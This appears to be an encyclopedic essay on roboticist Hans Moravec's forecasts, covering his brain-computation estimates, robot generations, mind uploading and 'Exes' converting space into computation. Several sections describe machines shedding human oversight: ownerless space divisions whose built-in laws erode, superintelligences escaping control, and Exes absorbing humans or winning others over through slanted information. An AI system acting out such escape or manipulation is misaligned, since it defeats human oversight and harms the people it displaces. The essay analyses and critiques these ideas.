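# Hans Moravec's Vision of Superintelligent "Exes" Turning the Universe into Mind

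## Who Hans Moravec was and what he predicted

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist. At Stanford University in the 1970s, he programmed a camera-equipped cart to navigate around obstacles, and in 1980 he joined the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He is at least as well known for arguing, in several essays and the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), that machines would match human intelligence before the middle of the twenty-first century. He also traced the consequences much further than most forecasters do.

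In Moravec's forecast, robots improve until they do every job better than people, around 2040. Companies operate without human staff, and people live on the taxes those companies pay. The companies move heavy industry and risky research into space, where both are cheaper. Some of these space divisions keep running without owners after their parent companies go bankrupt. Some humans also turn themselves into machines and leave Earth. Moravec calls both kinds "Exes". They trade, compete, redesign themselves and rebuild the matter around them into ever finer computing machinery, until almost everything that happens in their region of space is thought. This region expands, eventually at nearly the speed of light. Biological humans keep Earth as a protected reserve until the region absorbs it, after which humanity survives only as information inside it.

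### A roboticist and a slow robot

Moravec's father, an engineer in Czechoslovakia, fled the Russian advance in 1944 on a tricycle loaded with tools and food. He met Moravec's mother in Austria, and the family moved to Canada in 1953. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile in Wired, traces Moravec's interest in robots to the age of four, when he and his father built a wooden man that danced when they turned a crank. In high school, a fellow student insisted that no machine could ever be truly human. Moravec asked at what point the humanness would disappear if someone replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same work. He kept thinking about that question for the rest of his career.

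In his more practical doctoral work at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Moravec programmed a cart to avoid obstacles. The cart took pictures from several positions, compared them to estimate distances, planned a path, rolled about a metre and stopped to take more pictures. In his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), Moravec reported several successful indoor courses of 20 metres, each taking about five hours. On an outdoor run, the cart got round two obstacles and hit the third. Each stop took 10 to 15 minutes of computing, and Moravec complained of the program's "excruciating slowness".

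The slowness gave Moravec his central idea, that computers were too weak to be fully intelligent, by a factor of perhaps a million. John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory and supervised the thesis, believed that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec (1998), in the *Preface* to *Robot*, recalls why he came to disagree. One camera image held about a million points. Just going through every point took the laboratory's computer seconds, and matching the views from two eyes took hours, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. He concluded that clever programming would not close a gap of that size.

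If that is right, Moravec could estimate a date by measuring the gap and extending the curve of computing power per dollar, which had risen fairly regularly for decades. He could not have done this for a missing insight, because nobody can say when one will turn up.

### Measuring a brain

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Picking one of N alternatives takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight takes three. In *The Endless Frontier and the Thinking Machine* (1978) Moravec turned this into a measure of computing. If a device can pass from its present state to any of N equally likely next states in a time t, its power is

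power = log₂ N / t bits per second.

A PDP-10, the usual research computer of the day, carried out a million instructions per second, each one a choice among 2²⁷ possibilities. That is 27 million bits per second, which Moravec reduced to about 10 million to allow for inefficiencies. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The brain's rate is then between one and four million times the computer's, and he put the ratio at a million.

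Moravec later preferred a cruder unit, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. His 1999 Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots* describes an instruction as a very basic task, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. He also relied more heavily on a second way of estimating the brain's computing power, based on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and computer vision programs do a similar job, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue.

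Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets the calculation out. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement. The retina delivers about ten such million-point reports a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each edge or movement it detects. So matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and that gives 100 million MIPS for the whole of it. (For memory, Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes.)

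Most of the uncertainty comes from the last multiplication. Ten years earlier, in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec noted that the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. He multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 million MIPS. His later estimate is ten times higher only because he dropped the compromise and used volume alone. Using neuron count alone would have given 1 million MIPS.

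Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) reports that computing power doubled every two years up to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. At one doubling a year, a hundredfold error shifts the date by less than seven years, so this uncertainty did not undermine his prediction. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Moravec also checked his estimate against computer chess, but this check is weaker than he made it sound. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, roughly a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he counted the result as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

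Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS assumed efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, which he conceded was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. Copying a person's brain neuron by neuron would therefore take more computing power.

### Four generations of robots

Faster hardware would be useless without software, so Moravec also had to explain how the software would develop. He expected robotics to retrace the evolution of animal minds, adding abilities in roughly the order in which vertebrates acquired them. He called the machines "universal robots" because one body would run many programs, as a personal computer does. He predicted four generations, each taking about a decade. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he gave dates and computing power for each generation, and in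 *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he raised the power required.

| Generation | Dates (1993) | New ability | Comparable animal | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Moves about and handles objects under fixed programs | Lizard | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Learns from success and failure | Mouse | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Rehearses actions in a simulated world | Monkey | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
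| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Reasons and generalises | Human | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

A first-generation robot that fails at a kitchen task keeps failing until someone changes the program or the kitchen. A second-generation robot learns from mistakes it makes in the real kitchen. Its "conditioning" software sends a reward signal when a job goes well and a penalty signal when, say, the robot hits something, and actions that earn rewards become more likely. A third-generation robot makes most of its mistakes in simulation, because it keeps a running model of its surroundings, including the people in them, and can practice a job in the model many times before touching anything. The fourth generation combines that model with a reasoning program. If someone told such a robot that water was running in the bathtub, it could use the model to foresee the overflow and go to turn off the tap.

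The even spacing comes from matching each animal's brain to the rising curve of computer power. Moravec estimated that large computers were gaining as much capacity each decade as the largest nervous systems had gained every hundred million years.

Moravec's best evidence that more computing power leads to better AI software was historical. He pointed out that computers improved enormously from 1960 to 1990, but artificial intelligence researchers kept moving to cheaper machines and stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 their machines began doubling in power each year, and within a few years programs were reading text, recognising speech and driving vans across the country. This fits his view well, but it is a correlation over one decade, drawn from tasks much closer to a lizard's abilities than a human's.

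Moravec's dates were less firm than they look in the table. In a 1993 essay he gave the human-class robot 3 million MIPS, although he estimated the brain at 10 million. He thought the schedule "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", and in the slides for a later talk, *Robots*, he moved the first universal robots to 2020.

### Uploading and pattern identity

Moravec thought humans would not have to stay behind while this happens, because they could become machines. Moving a human mind from its brain into a machine is now usually called uploading, but Moravec called it downloading or transmigration. He described a procedure for it in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) and repeated it for years with small changes.

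Moravec imagined a surgery that would move a human mind into a computer while the patient stayed awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans a clump of about 100 neurons, and writes a program that models them. The program runs on a computer beside the table and receives the same signals as the neurons. Tiny relays let it take the clump's place in the brain. The patient switches the relays on and off with a button and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. At the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is on the computer, where it can run a thousand times faster, edit itself, keep backup copies or travel by laser beam.

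The story is effective because nobody seems to die at any point. But the button is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program is designed to send the rest of the brain the same signals that the clump would have sent. The patient would therefore report no difference even if something had been lost.

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, also offered squeamish people a quicker method, which was to scan the whole brain at once and build a new person from the scan. The obvious objection is that the new person is a copy, and the original is either still lying on the table or dead. Moravec called the assumption behind this objection "body identity", the view that a person is the particular stuff of a particular body. He proposed "pattern identity" instead, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery carries it. He wrote,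 "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

Moravec tested the idea on a matter transmitter, a science-fiction device that takes a traveller apart and sends a description to a receiver, which rebuilds the traveller from local atoms. The traveller dies on the body view but survives on the pattern view. If two receivers pick up the signal, Moravec answered, both arrivals are the traveller, just as a sentence printed in many books is still one sentence. But a person is a process as well as a pattern, so the two will start to differ as soon as they have separate experiences. Destroying one at the instant of arrival kills nobody, but destroying one after a year murders "a unique human being". A backup tape therefore saves a person as they were when it was made, which Moravec thought was most of what matters.

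Much of the forecast depends on whether pattern identity is true. If it is, a human who leaves Earth as a machine has survived, and perhaps so has anyone whose pattern the machines later reconstruct from records. If it is false, none of these people have survived, and the universe is filled with copies of them.

### Selection without biology

The forecast also depends on Darwinian selection. When things copy themselves with variations that affect how well the copies last, the variants that last and spread best come to dominate. This process requires neither intent nor genes. Moravec wrote in 1978 that "societies and economies are as surely subject to evolutionary pressures as biological organisms," and concluded that those able to sustain the fastest expansion end up dominant.

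Machines differ from animals in that someone designs them. An engineer, or later a machine improving itself, can switch to a new material in one step, while a species has to change gradually. But designers are poor at predicting things more complicated than themselves, so many designs will turn out to be mistakes. Moravec therefore kept selection as "the final arbiter" even among superintelligences.

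The forecast feels inevitable to those who accept it because a society that rejects intelligent machines would be outgrown by one that adopts them. This argument assumes that nobody can hold rival societies to a common rule. Moravec recognized this, and in 1978 he dismissed a worldwide decision to stop as an "evil and unlikely miracle".

### From magazine article to book

Moravec had a first version of *Today's Computers* by July 1976, and the science fiction magazine Analog bought the article in 1978. It proposed wiring together millions of microprocessors, at a cost of billions of dollars, to produce a humanlike machine in perhaps ten years. According to the *Preface*, updates to the article predicted multimillion-dollar computers with this ability in twenty years. *Mind Children*, published by Harvard University Press, predicted it in ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years,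 and *Robot* in thousand-dollar computers, again in forty years. The predicted date moved from 1988 to about 2038, but the price also fell about a millionfold, so the first and last forecasts do not describe quite the same event.

Between the books, Moravec wrote essays, among them *The Universal Robot* (1991) and *The Age of Robots*, and a book that was never published. He called it *The Age of Mind* and then *Mind Age*, and Bantam was to publish it. In *Moravec's Mind Age*, Tom Easton (1997) recalls that he received the manuscript as Analog's book columnist, wrote a review, and shelved it when Bantam cancelled the book. Easton's summary shows that the manuscript already described a universe converted into "computational apparatus and sheer mind". According to Platt, Moravec was looking for a publisher in 1995. Oxford University Press eventually published *Robot*, and reviews began in the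 autumn of 1998, although the book is dated 1999.

Moravec was developing the ideas in the late chapters of *Robot* years before the book appeared. *The Age of Robots*, written five years before he signed the book's preface, already includes the pension for all humanity, the banishment of enhanced humans to space and the word "Ex". His essays from the 1990s are therefore good evidence of his reasoning in *Robot*, as long as each quotation is dated. His numbers require more care because he kept revising them. By 1998, his estimate of the computing power needed for a human-class robot was about thirty times his 1993 figure.

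## 1978 to 1988: from robots in space to Mind Children

Moravec's first argument that machines would inherit the universe was based on cost. He made it in two 1978 essays, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* and *The Endless Frontier and the Thinking Machine*. Most of each essay is about computers and the evolution of intelligence, but in the closing pages Moravec considers the expense of keeping people alive in space and works out who would end up living there. Most readers saw both essays later. His online curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, dates the Analog printing of the first to February 1979 and places the second in a 1982 anthology edited by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle.

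The best-known plan for living in space at the time was physicist Gerard O'Neill's proposal for enormous orbiting habitats with air, soil and artificial gravity. Moravec expected people to build some of these "little Earths", but he didn't expect them to matter for long.

### The case for machines in space

A person in space needs heavy machinery to reproduce conditions on Earth, while a probe can fly unprotected through vacuum and radiation. Moravec compared two American programmes, Apollo, which carried people to the Moon for forty billion dollars, and Viking, which sent only machines to Mars for one billion. He argued that if Viking's machines had matched human abilities, we would have learned more about Mars from their years there than we learned about the Moon from Apollo. But the Viking landers could do only a few simple jobs, so the lower cost becomes a reason to leave people at home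 only once machines can think.

Moravec expected truly smart machines by 2010, based on a comparison with evolution. By his count, evolution took 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach us. Technology's steps took about thirty years each, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980. Three points chosen after the fact are weak evidence for a date. He made a better case that intelligence isn't a freak accident by pointing out that octopuses, crows and mammals each evolved it independently, from ancestors that lacked it.

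He also saw no reason for machines to stop at the human level. Physics sets a minimum energy for producing a bit of information, and the minimum is proportional to temperature. Moravec applied it to his estimate of the brain's computing rate, at roughly room temperature (300 kelvin):

40 × 10¹² bits per second × 300 K × 0.96 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit per kelvin ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ watts.

He assumed the brain uses 40 watts, which is several hundred million times the minimum. Better hardware could therefore get far more thought out of the same sunlight.

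Moravec expected the first industries in space to be conventional, with people supervising machines that processed materials bought from Earth or from human settlements. Solar-powered robot factories in the asteroids would follow. Robots would dig up raw material, refine it into metals, plastics and semiconductors, and build more robots and factories. If each year every factory builds r new ones and a fraction w of factories wears out, N factories become N(1 + r − w)ᵗ after t years. The number of factories grows exponentially when r is larger than w. Moravec pointed out that an owner would become "very, very rich" by skimming off a small part of the output.

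People would slow this growth because they need expensive housing and multiply slowly. Moravec expected the first societies in space to mix humans and machines, with the humans acting more and more as "a parasitic drag". Communities with fewer people per machine would expand faster and soon make up most of the solar system's intelligent activity. The human share could shrink this way without anyone dying. If the human population in space grew by 2 per cent a year and the machine population by 20 per cent, after 43 years there would be more than twice as many people, but the ratio of people to machines would have fallen to a thousandth of what it was. Barring "prior claims", Moravec concluded, "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe."

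Moravec gave two reasons to hurry towards this. The first was that if the United States stopped alone, it would lose to the Soviet military or to its trading partners. The second was that a virus, an asteroid or an invasion from the stars would sooner or later destroy any civilisation that stayed small. A larger civilisation can survive larger disasters, which are rarer, so he argued that one that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

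Lasting forever is mathematically possible. If the risk of destruction is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent. If the risk stays constant, however small, the chance is zero. Moravec gave no reason to think the risk would fall fast enough. His list of dangers also left out the machines themselves.

Moravec's essays included two consolations for humans. The machines would take along the information in our minds and genes, and could rebuild a human community if they ever had reason to. People who wanted to see the future for themselves could upload their minds. Moravec rejected genetic engineering as an alternative because it meant "building robots out of protein", a material that works only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. A human brain transplanted into a robot body would do better in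 space, but it would be no cleverer.

### The genetic takeover

In *Mind Children*, Moravec placed this economic argument within a history of evolution, presenting the competition between people and machines as the latest stage of a process that began billions of years ago.

Moravec starts *After Life*, his 1989 adaptation of the book, with the billion or so bits of information in human DNA, which evolution found by blind trial and error over at least three billion years. Nervous systems that could learn then let an animal try a new behaviour without growing a new body. Some animals passed on by example what they had learned, and humans did so through language. Foresight let people reject a bad idea before trying it. Printing and computers sped up the process further, until people were using technology to rediscover in years what biological evolution had taken millions of years to find.

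In his 1978 essay for Analog, Moravec explains why he regarded all this as a single process. Genes and cultures both search through possible designs, and an exhaustive search quickly becomes hopeless. A device with 30 on-off switches has about a billion settings. A designer who can perfect the switches in three separate groups of ten needs only about 3,000 trials, although the result will usually fall short of the best possible design. Evolution worked in similar stages, building cells, then organs, then animals. Engineers also work in stages, but they can predict simple outcomes and copy one another's successes.

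The phrase "genetic takeover" comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals. A growing crystal can copy the flaws in its structure, and some flaws might help it spread. Cairns-Smith suggested that organic molecules first survived by helping the clay multiply, then began to copy themselves, and eventually made the clay unnecessary. Tim Tyler, in *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of references to the chemist's work, notes that Moravec devotes pages 3 and 4 of *Mind Children* to the theory. Moravec had already made the theory the theme of a talk at the first Artificial Life conference in 1987, which became a book chapter, *Human Culture* (1989).

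In Moravec's version, humans are the clay. Our culture was once stored entirely in human heads, then partly in books, and now increasingly in computers. It still depends on people to keep it going, but less each year. For Moravec, the takeover is complete when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. At that point, he writes, "our DNA will find itself out of a job", and humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

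The clay story is a weak precedent. Tyler quotes the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who rejected it partly because nobody had convincingly shown that clay crystals pass on their flaws. But Moravec's argument doesn't depend on it, because if machines can do all three things, culture can continue without us however life began.

A bigger difficulty is that "without us" can mean either that machines no longer need humans or that they have replaced them. The first doesn't imply the second, since bacteria don't need us either and we live alongside them. To get from independence to takeover, Moravec must also claim that people and machines will compete for the same resources and that people will lose. He had supplied that claim in 1978, when he called intelligent machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". The takeover argument therefore still depends on the economics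 of the earlier essays, and it would fail if anything kept people and machines from competing.

For the physical work machines would have to do to meet the condition, Moravec had a design called the bush robot. Its arm splits into smaller arms, which split again, down to fingers a few nanometres across. Sad Pony Mathematician's *Let's Read* (2018), a blogger's summary of *Mind Children*, explains that such a robot could assemble almost anything, including a copy of itself. NASA later paid for a two-year study of the idea, and in their final report Moravec and a colleague concluded that it was too far ahead of existing technology to be urgent.

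John McCarthy, Moravec's old supervisor, reviewed *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press before it appeared. He recommended publication and found the later chapters more interesting than the earlier ones, but thought the book should be "more frank about its wishful thinking", especially about very small computers. His report survives in an archive of Stanford computer files as SAILDART's *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986).

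Moravec's forecast of computing power has done better. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls it "remarkably accurate", but points out that language models now write and program well while robots are still rarely used outside factories. So machines are further along in improving themselves than in maintaining or reproducing themselves, since even a program that can write its own successor depends on people to mine the metal, build the chips and repair the power lines.

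### Why an immortal cannot stay the same

Moravec thought that people had mixed interests in the takeover, though it sounds like bad news for everyone alive. Our genes usually survive us in our relatives, but most of what we have learned dies with us. We therefore have less reason to stay biological for the sake of our minds than for the sake of our bodies, and uploading would let our minds continue without biology.

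In *After Life*, Moravec describes the first changes you make after being uploaded. You turn your speed up a thousandfold. When a cup takes half a second to fall, you now have eight minutes to decide whether to catch it, and you are bored for most of that time. So you edit your program to delay boredom. Your trains of thought then grow so long that you need more short-term memory. You also need more long-term memory, because you now experience about eighty years each month.

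So far you have chosen every change. But other minds are improving too, and many have better skills than yours. You can copy those skills, and Moravec thinks the incentive to do so "will be overwhelming". Even your enlarged memory can't hold everything, so each new skill pushes out something older. Others are also copying pieces of you. Moravec predicts, "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences." Individuals become temporary bundles of memories and abilities, much as an animal is a temporary bundle of its species' genes.

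In *Mind Children* he applies this to artificial minds as well as to former humans. Any mind that hopes to live forever "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside". A mortal species can adapt as its members die and different ones replace them, but an immortal mind has to do all the changing itself. Otherwise, competitors that do change will eventually push it aside. Changing lets it survive, but in time it has little in common with the person who had the operation.

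This is hard to reconcile with pattern identity. Moravec counted two copies of a person as different people after only a year apart, and an upload that has spent a thousand years replacing its memories has surely moved much further from the original. Moravec could reply that every step was small, and that adults have also lost most of what they were at five. That reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. He had introduced uploading as a way for "you and I, personally" to take part in the future, and on this account we take part in its beginning and then gradually turn into somebody else.

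The argument also assumes that nobody can opt out, though some animals do. Horseshoe crabs have kept roughly the same body for more than 400 million years because what they do still works where they live. An old-fashioned upload might also survive unchanged in some undisturbed place. Moravec's reason to doubt it is that his machines would keep spreading and rebuilding every place they reach.

### A civilisation spreading from the sun

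In the book's most famous passage, Moravec extends uploading and the mixing of minds beyond people. Whales, elephants and perhaps giant squid have brains larger than ours, and their thoughts could be combined with our own. Simpler organisms could contribute at least the information in their DNA. The result would be a "supercivilization" that combines the life of the whole solar system, "constantly improving and extending itself, spreading outward from the sun, converting nonlife into mind". Other such civilizations may be growing elsewhere. If two meet, they might merge, and eventually the entire universe could become one "extended thinking entity".

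Moravec had been revising this passage for ten years. In the Analog essay he called the result a "super-consciousness" and suggested that it might include life from Mars and Jupiter. In 1978 he suggested "fusion" as one possibility when two bubbles met. By the late 1980s he had changed this to "a negotiated merger", which leaves room for the two sides to disagree.

*After Life* ends with this passage, but in *Mind Children* it appears earlier, in the fourth chapter, "Grandfather Clause", which is about uploading. (In law, a grandfather clause exempts people from a new rule that would otherwise shut them out.) In that context, Moravec is describing what happens when minds of every origin, including human ones, pool what they know. He offers almost no mechanism here for turning rock into thought, which he worked out in the 1990s.

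In the chapter "Wildlife," Moravec adds parasites to his account. Any large system that copies information will sometimes make errors, and some of those errors will promote their own copying. A reader's review of *Mind Children* on LibraryThing describes his example of a breakdown on ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, in which one corrupted piece of data infected the whole network. Moravec expected such accidents to produce a digital wildlife that would evolve and even reproduce sexually, because mixing two programs gives more variety than copying one.

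Moravec extended the idea to interstellar messages. A radio message could contain plans for an enticing machine. If a civilisation built it, the machine would destroy its builders and use their resources to broadcast the message again. The message needs no intelligence, since it only has to reach another listener. Moravec offered this as one explanation for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when the galaxy seems to have had plenty of time to produce them. The idea also makes the supercivilisation look less secure, because the faster its members share memories and skills, the faster a harmful one can spread.

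In Sad Pony Mathematician's summary of the chapter, Moravec argues that selection favours cooperation in settled times and betrayal in emergencies. Gut bacteria, for example, are usually harmless, but if the gut is punctured they multiply and may kill their host. The puncture suggests that the host is dying anyway, so the bacteria have little to gain from restraint. By the same logic, superintelligences would be safest to live with when they expect to keep dealing with one another for a long time.

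In "Breakout", the last chapter, superintelligences escape human control and the region they occupy grows at nearly the speed of light. Sad Pony Mathematician connects this ending with *Time Without End*, a 1979 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson on whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. Dyson argued that it could, by thinking more and more slowly. At a temperature T, a mind has thoughts at a rate proportional to T, and each thought uses energy proportional to T, so its power consumption is proportional to T². If T falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, the total number of thoughts grows without limit while the total energy stays finite. Getting rid of waste heat is harder at low temperatures, so Dyson's minds would also have to hibernate. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it keeps speeding up,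 such minds could not cool below a certain temperature, and the scheme fails.

Some older ideas resemble Moravec's, though there is no sign that he drew on them. Centauri Dreams (2025), a website about interstellar travel, describes Cosmism, the philosophy of the nineteenth-century Russian Nikolai Fyodorov, who believed human immortality required travel to the stars. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, belonged to the same tradition. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter on early writing about self-reproducing machines, finds the fear that machines might displace humans in nineteenth-century authors such as Samuel Butler. It also discusses the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined mechanised humans settling space while unaltered humans stayed on Earth in what amounted to a well-run zoo.

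### What the 1988 book left for humans

In the prologue to *Mind Children*, Moravec expects people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like elderly parents, to fade away. The book contains very little that resembles Bernal's zoo or Moravec's later idea of Earth as a reserve. He doesn't set aside a territory for people or describe any law that would oblige the machines to look after them.

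Biological humans appear in *After Life* mainly as a warning. They spend their long lives "staring stupidly" at machines that describe their latest discoveries in baby talk. Moravec uses the scene to make uploading attractive but never explains who would feed these people or what would stop the machines from taking their planet.

Moravec does offer preservation as information. Uploaded minds and the contents of human DNA go into the common store, where he thought they would be safer than they are now, and superintelligent archaeologists might one day bring back the dead. Whether that counts as keeping humans alive depends, again, on pattern identity. The book contains no plan for someone who rejects that view and wants to go on living on Earth in an ordinary body. Moravec added one in the 1990s, with the pension and the protected Earth.

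## 1992 to 1999: how the Exes turn space into a cyberspace

In a series of talks and essays in the 1990s, Moravec explained how robots that mine asteroids and build factories would turn into a "cyberspace", his name for a region of space where every activity is computation.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, a talk for the American Library Association, Moravec (1992) argued that robots would fill the space around them and then have to make better use of what they already held. Asbahr (1992) posted the text on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, as *Hans Moravec's Speech*, and the transhumanist magazine Extropy printed it the following March. In June 1993 Moravec coined the word "Ex" in *The Age of Robots* and described how Exes would live, but he did not go on to describe them turning space into a cyberspace. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) combined the two accounts and added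 a second, faster wave of expansion.

### How a company loses its owners

In Moravec's 1978 scenario, machines went into space because they cost less to keep there than people do. In the 1990s he gave a more specific reason. By the middle of the twenty-first century, he predicted, automated factories would make ordinary goods so cheaply that nobody would earn much from them. A company could pay its taxes only by inventing new products faster than its rivals. That would take enormous research projects, but voters on Earth would put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities. The companies would therefore do their research in remote space, where they could build huge structures, experiment with extreme energies and isolate dangerous organisms at modest cost.

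A company first sends a small "seed" colony to an asteroid or a minor moon. Like the robot factories of the 1978 essays, the seed grows by using what it finds there, and it can reach almost any size. After that, very little has to travel, because the colony radios new product designs to its parent company on Earth and gets back news of how the products are selling.

Then some of the parent companies fail. Their space divisions have everything they need to keep running, but nobody supervises them any more. In an interview with Platt, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Such a division still has human laws built into its software, but those laws mostly concern people and taxes, which it rarely encounters. It also keeps redesigning itself without voters to direct the changes, so the laws gradually stop constraining it.

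An Ex can also start out as a person. Someone who wants to grow far beyond human limits gives up their legal status as a human, takes a severance payment and leaves Earth. This person's mind has never had laws built into it. Moravec expected the difference between ex-companies and ex-humans to blur as they traded designs.

The bankruptcies are a weak point in Moravec's forecast. When a company fails today, its creditors sell what it owns, and a working superintelligent laboratory would probably be its most valuable asset. Moravec doesn't explain why a rival wouldn't buy it. Perhaps no buyer could take possession of a distant facility that refused to cooperate, but such a facility could probably have refused its original owner too, and then the trouble would start long before any bankruptcy. The gap does little harm to the rest of the forecast, because even one unsold division could multiply,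 and the ex-humans would settle space even if there were no ex-companies.

In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec also predicts that company owners will disappear on Earth. Dewdney (1999) explains in *We, robots?*, a newspaper review of the book, that Moravec expected capitalism to end within a century because companies that pay their owners waste money that their competitors can spend on improving themselves. If so, firms would tend to shed their owners even when business was good.

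### Life among the Exes

Once free, Exes specialise. Some hold territory near a planet, close to the sun or among the comets, and others leave for the nearest stars. Some die, by mistake or by choice. They barter inventions, skills and entire personalities over a communications network. Small Exes merge into larger ones, and large ones divide or send out seed colonies. Moravec compared the scene to a drop of pond water under a microscope, except that some of the creatures may be as big as planets and can change their form by design.

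Exes mostly survive by rebuilding themselves rather than by having offspring, though each keeps a core of principles that it rarely alters. Selection still acts on them through growth. An Ex that chooses well gets bigger and has parts of its design copied, while one that chooses badly loses its matter to others. Parasites evolve too, and Moravec thought many would begin as components of larger beings. For example, a repair system might start copying itself for its own benefit.

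Moravec thought open warfare would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces", as he told Platt. This is true only of some fights. Suppose three Exes own 100 units of matter and energy each, and two of them fight until one has taken everything the other has left. If the fight destroys a fraction c of what the two owned, the winner finishes with

200 × (1 − c) units.

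The winner is weaker than the bystander only if c is more than a half, so equals have this reason to avoid fighting only when fighting is very destructive. This does not protect a weak Ex, because a much stronger neighbour loses almost nothing by absorbing it.

Moravec expected Exes to eat any neighbour that failed to keep up, reorganising its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts to serve their own goals. He thought this might be the usual fate of humans who stayed too long on Earth before emigrating, since they would arrive as beginners among much more powerful Exes. He compared them to newly hatched turtles scrambling down a beach under hungry birds. A few might escape into deep space, and others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, as graduating students do with company recruiters, or as Faust did with the devil.

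In January 2001 these passages caused an argument on a mailing list. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, quoted them from the 1999 book. Moravec had slightly improved the turtles' chances there by letting an ex-human spend the severance payment on a fast starship and leave in an unexpected direction, as one of many "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit". Atkins (2001) had doubted that Exes would lie in wait for newcomers, and replied that none of the quotations showed them doing so. Atkins read the passages as a survey of possible niches, with plenty of room for contracts, and added that human societies often strip people of their assets too.

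Atkins is right that Moravec describes no ambush. But a contract protects a newcomer only if somebody enforces it or if the newcomer has something to offer that a stronger party can't take. Moravec relied mainly on reputation for this protection, since Exes live a long time and remember who cheated them. That may work between Exes that expect to trade again, but it is less help to a newcomer who will no longer exist after the first deal.

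Moravec expected the Exes to become more diverse, although all this merging and eating might be expected to leave only one. On Earth, he wanted antitrust rules to break up companies that grew too large, but nobody applies those rules in space. The best support for his view in his essays is that distances seem longer to a mind that thinks faster. Light takes about 500 seconds to travel from the sun to the Earth, which would feel like sixteen years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. A very large, fast mind would therefore have trouble keeping its distant parts in step, and they might drift into separate minds. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec compared the effect to the old steady-state theory of the universe, in which new hydrogen atoms keep appearing as the cosmos expands. Slow communication doesn't guarantee diversity, however, because one Ex could still fill the galaxy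 with copies of itself that share the same core principles and don't need to consult each other.

### From land rush to cyberspace

From far away, the Exes' expansion looks physical at first. At its outer edge, the expansion wavefront, they turn raw matter into machinery for expanding further. Nobody owns the matter there, and the Exes that take it fastest grow fastest.

As the settled region gets larger, a smaller share of it lies at the edge. In a sphere of radius r with a frontier of thickness d, the frontier makes up

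1 − (1 − d/r)³

of the volume. If the frontier is one light year thick, its share is 27 per cent when the radius is ten light years and 0.3 per cent when the radius is a thousand. Almost all Exes therefore end up in the interior, with neighbours on every side and no unclaimed matter within reach.

Interior Exes still compete, through what Moravec called "boundary pressure, infiltration and persuasion". An Ex that understands matter better than its neighbour can take some of the neighbour's space by force, threats or convincing promises of the benefits of a merger. An Ex that understands minds better can hand out useful information with a slight slant that gradually wins others over to its purposes. Moravec thought the more powerful mind would nearly always win.

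Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* recorded a more everyday version of the idea before the cancelled book was due to appear in 1994. Moravec compared robots at the edge to frontiersmen and those in the interior to white-collar workers, who get ahead by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. He said any matter that an interior robot carries is worth more as a computer than as muscle.

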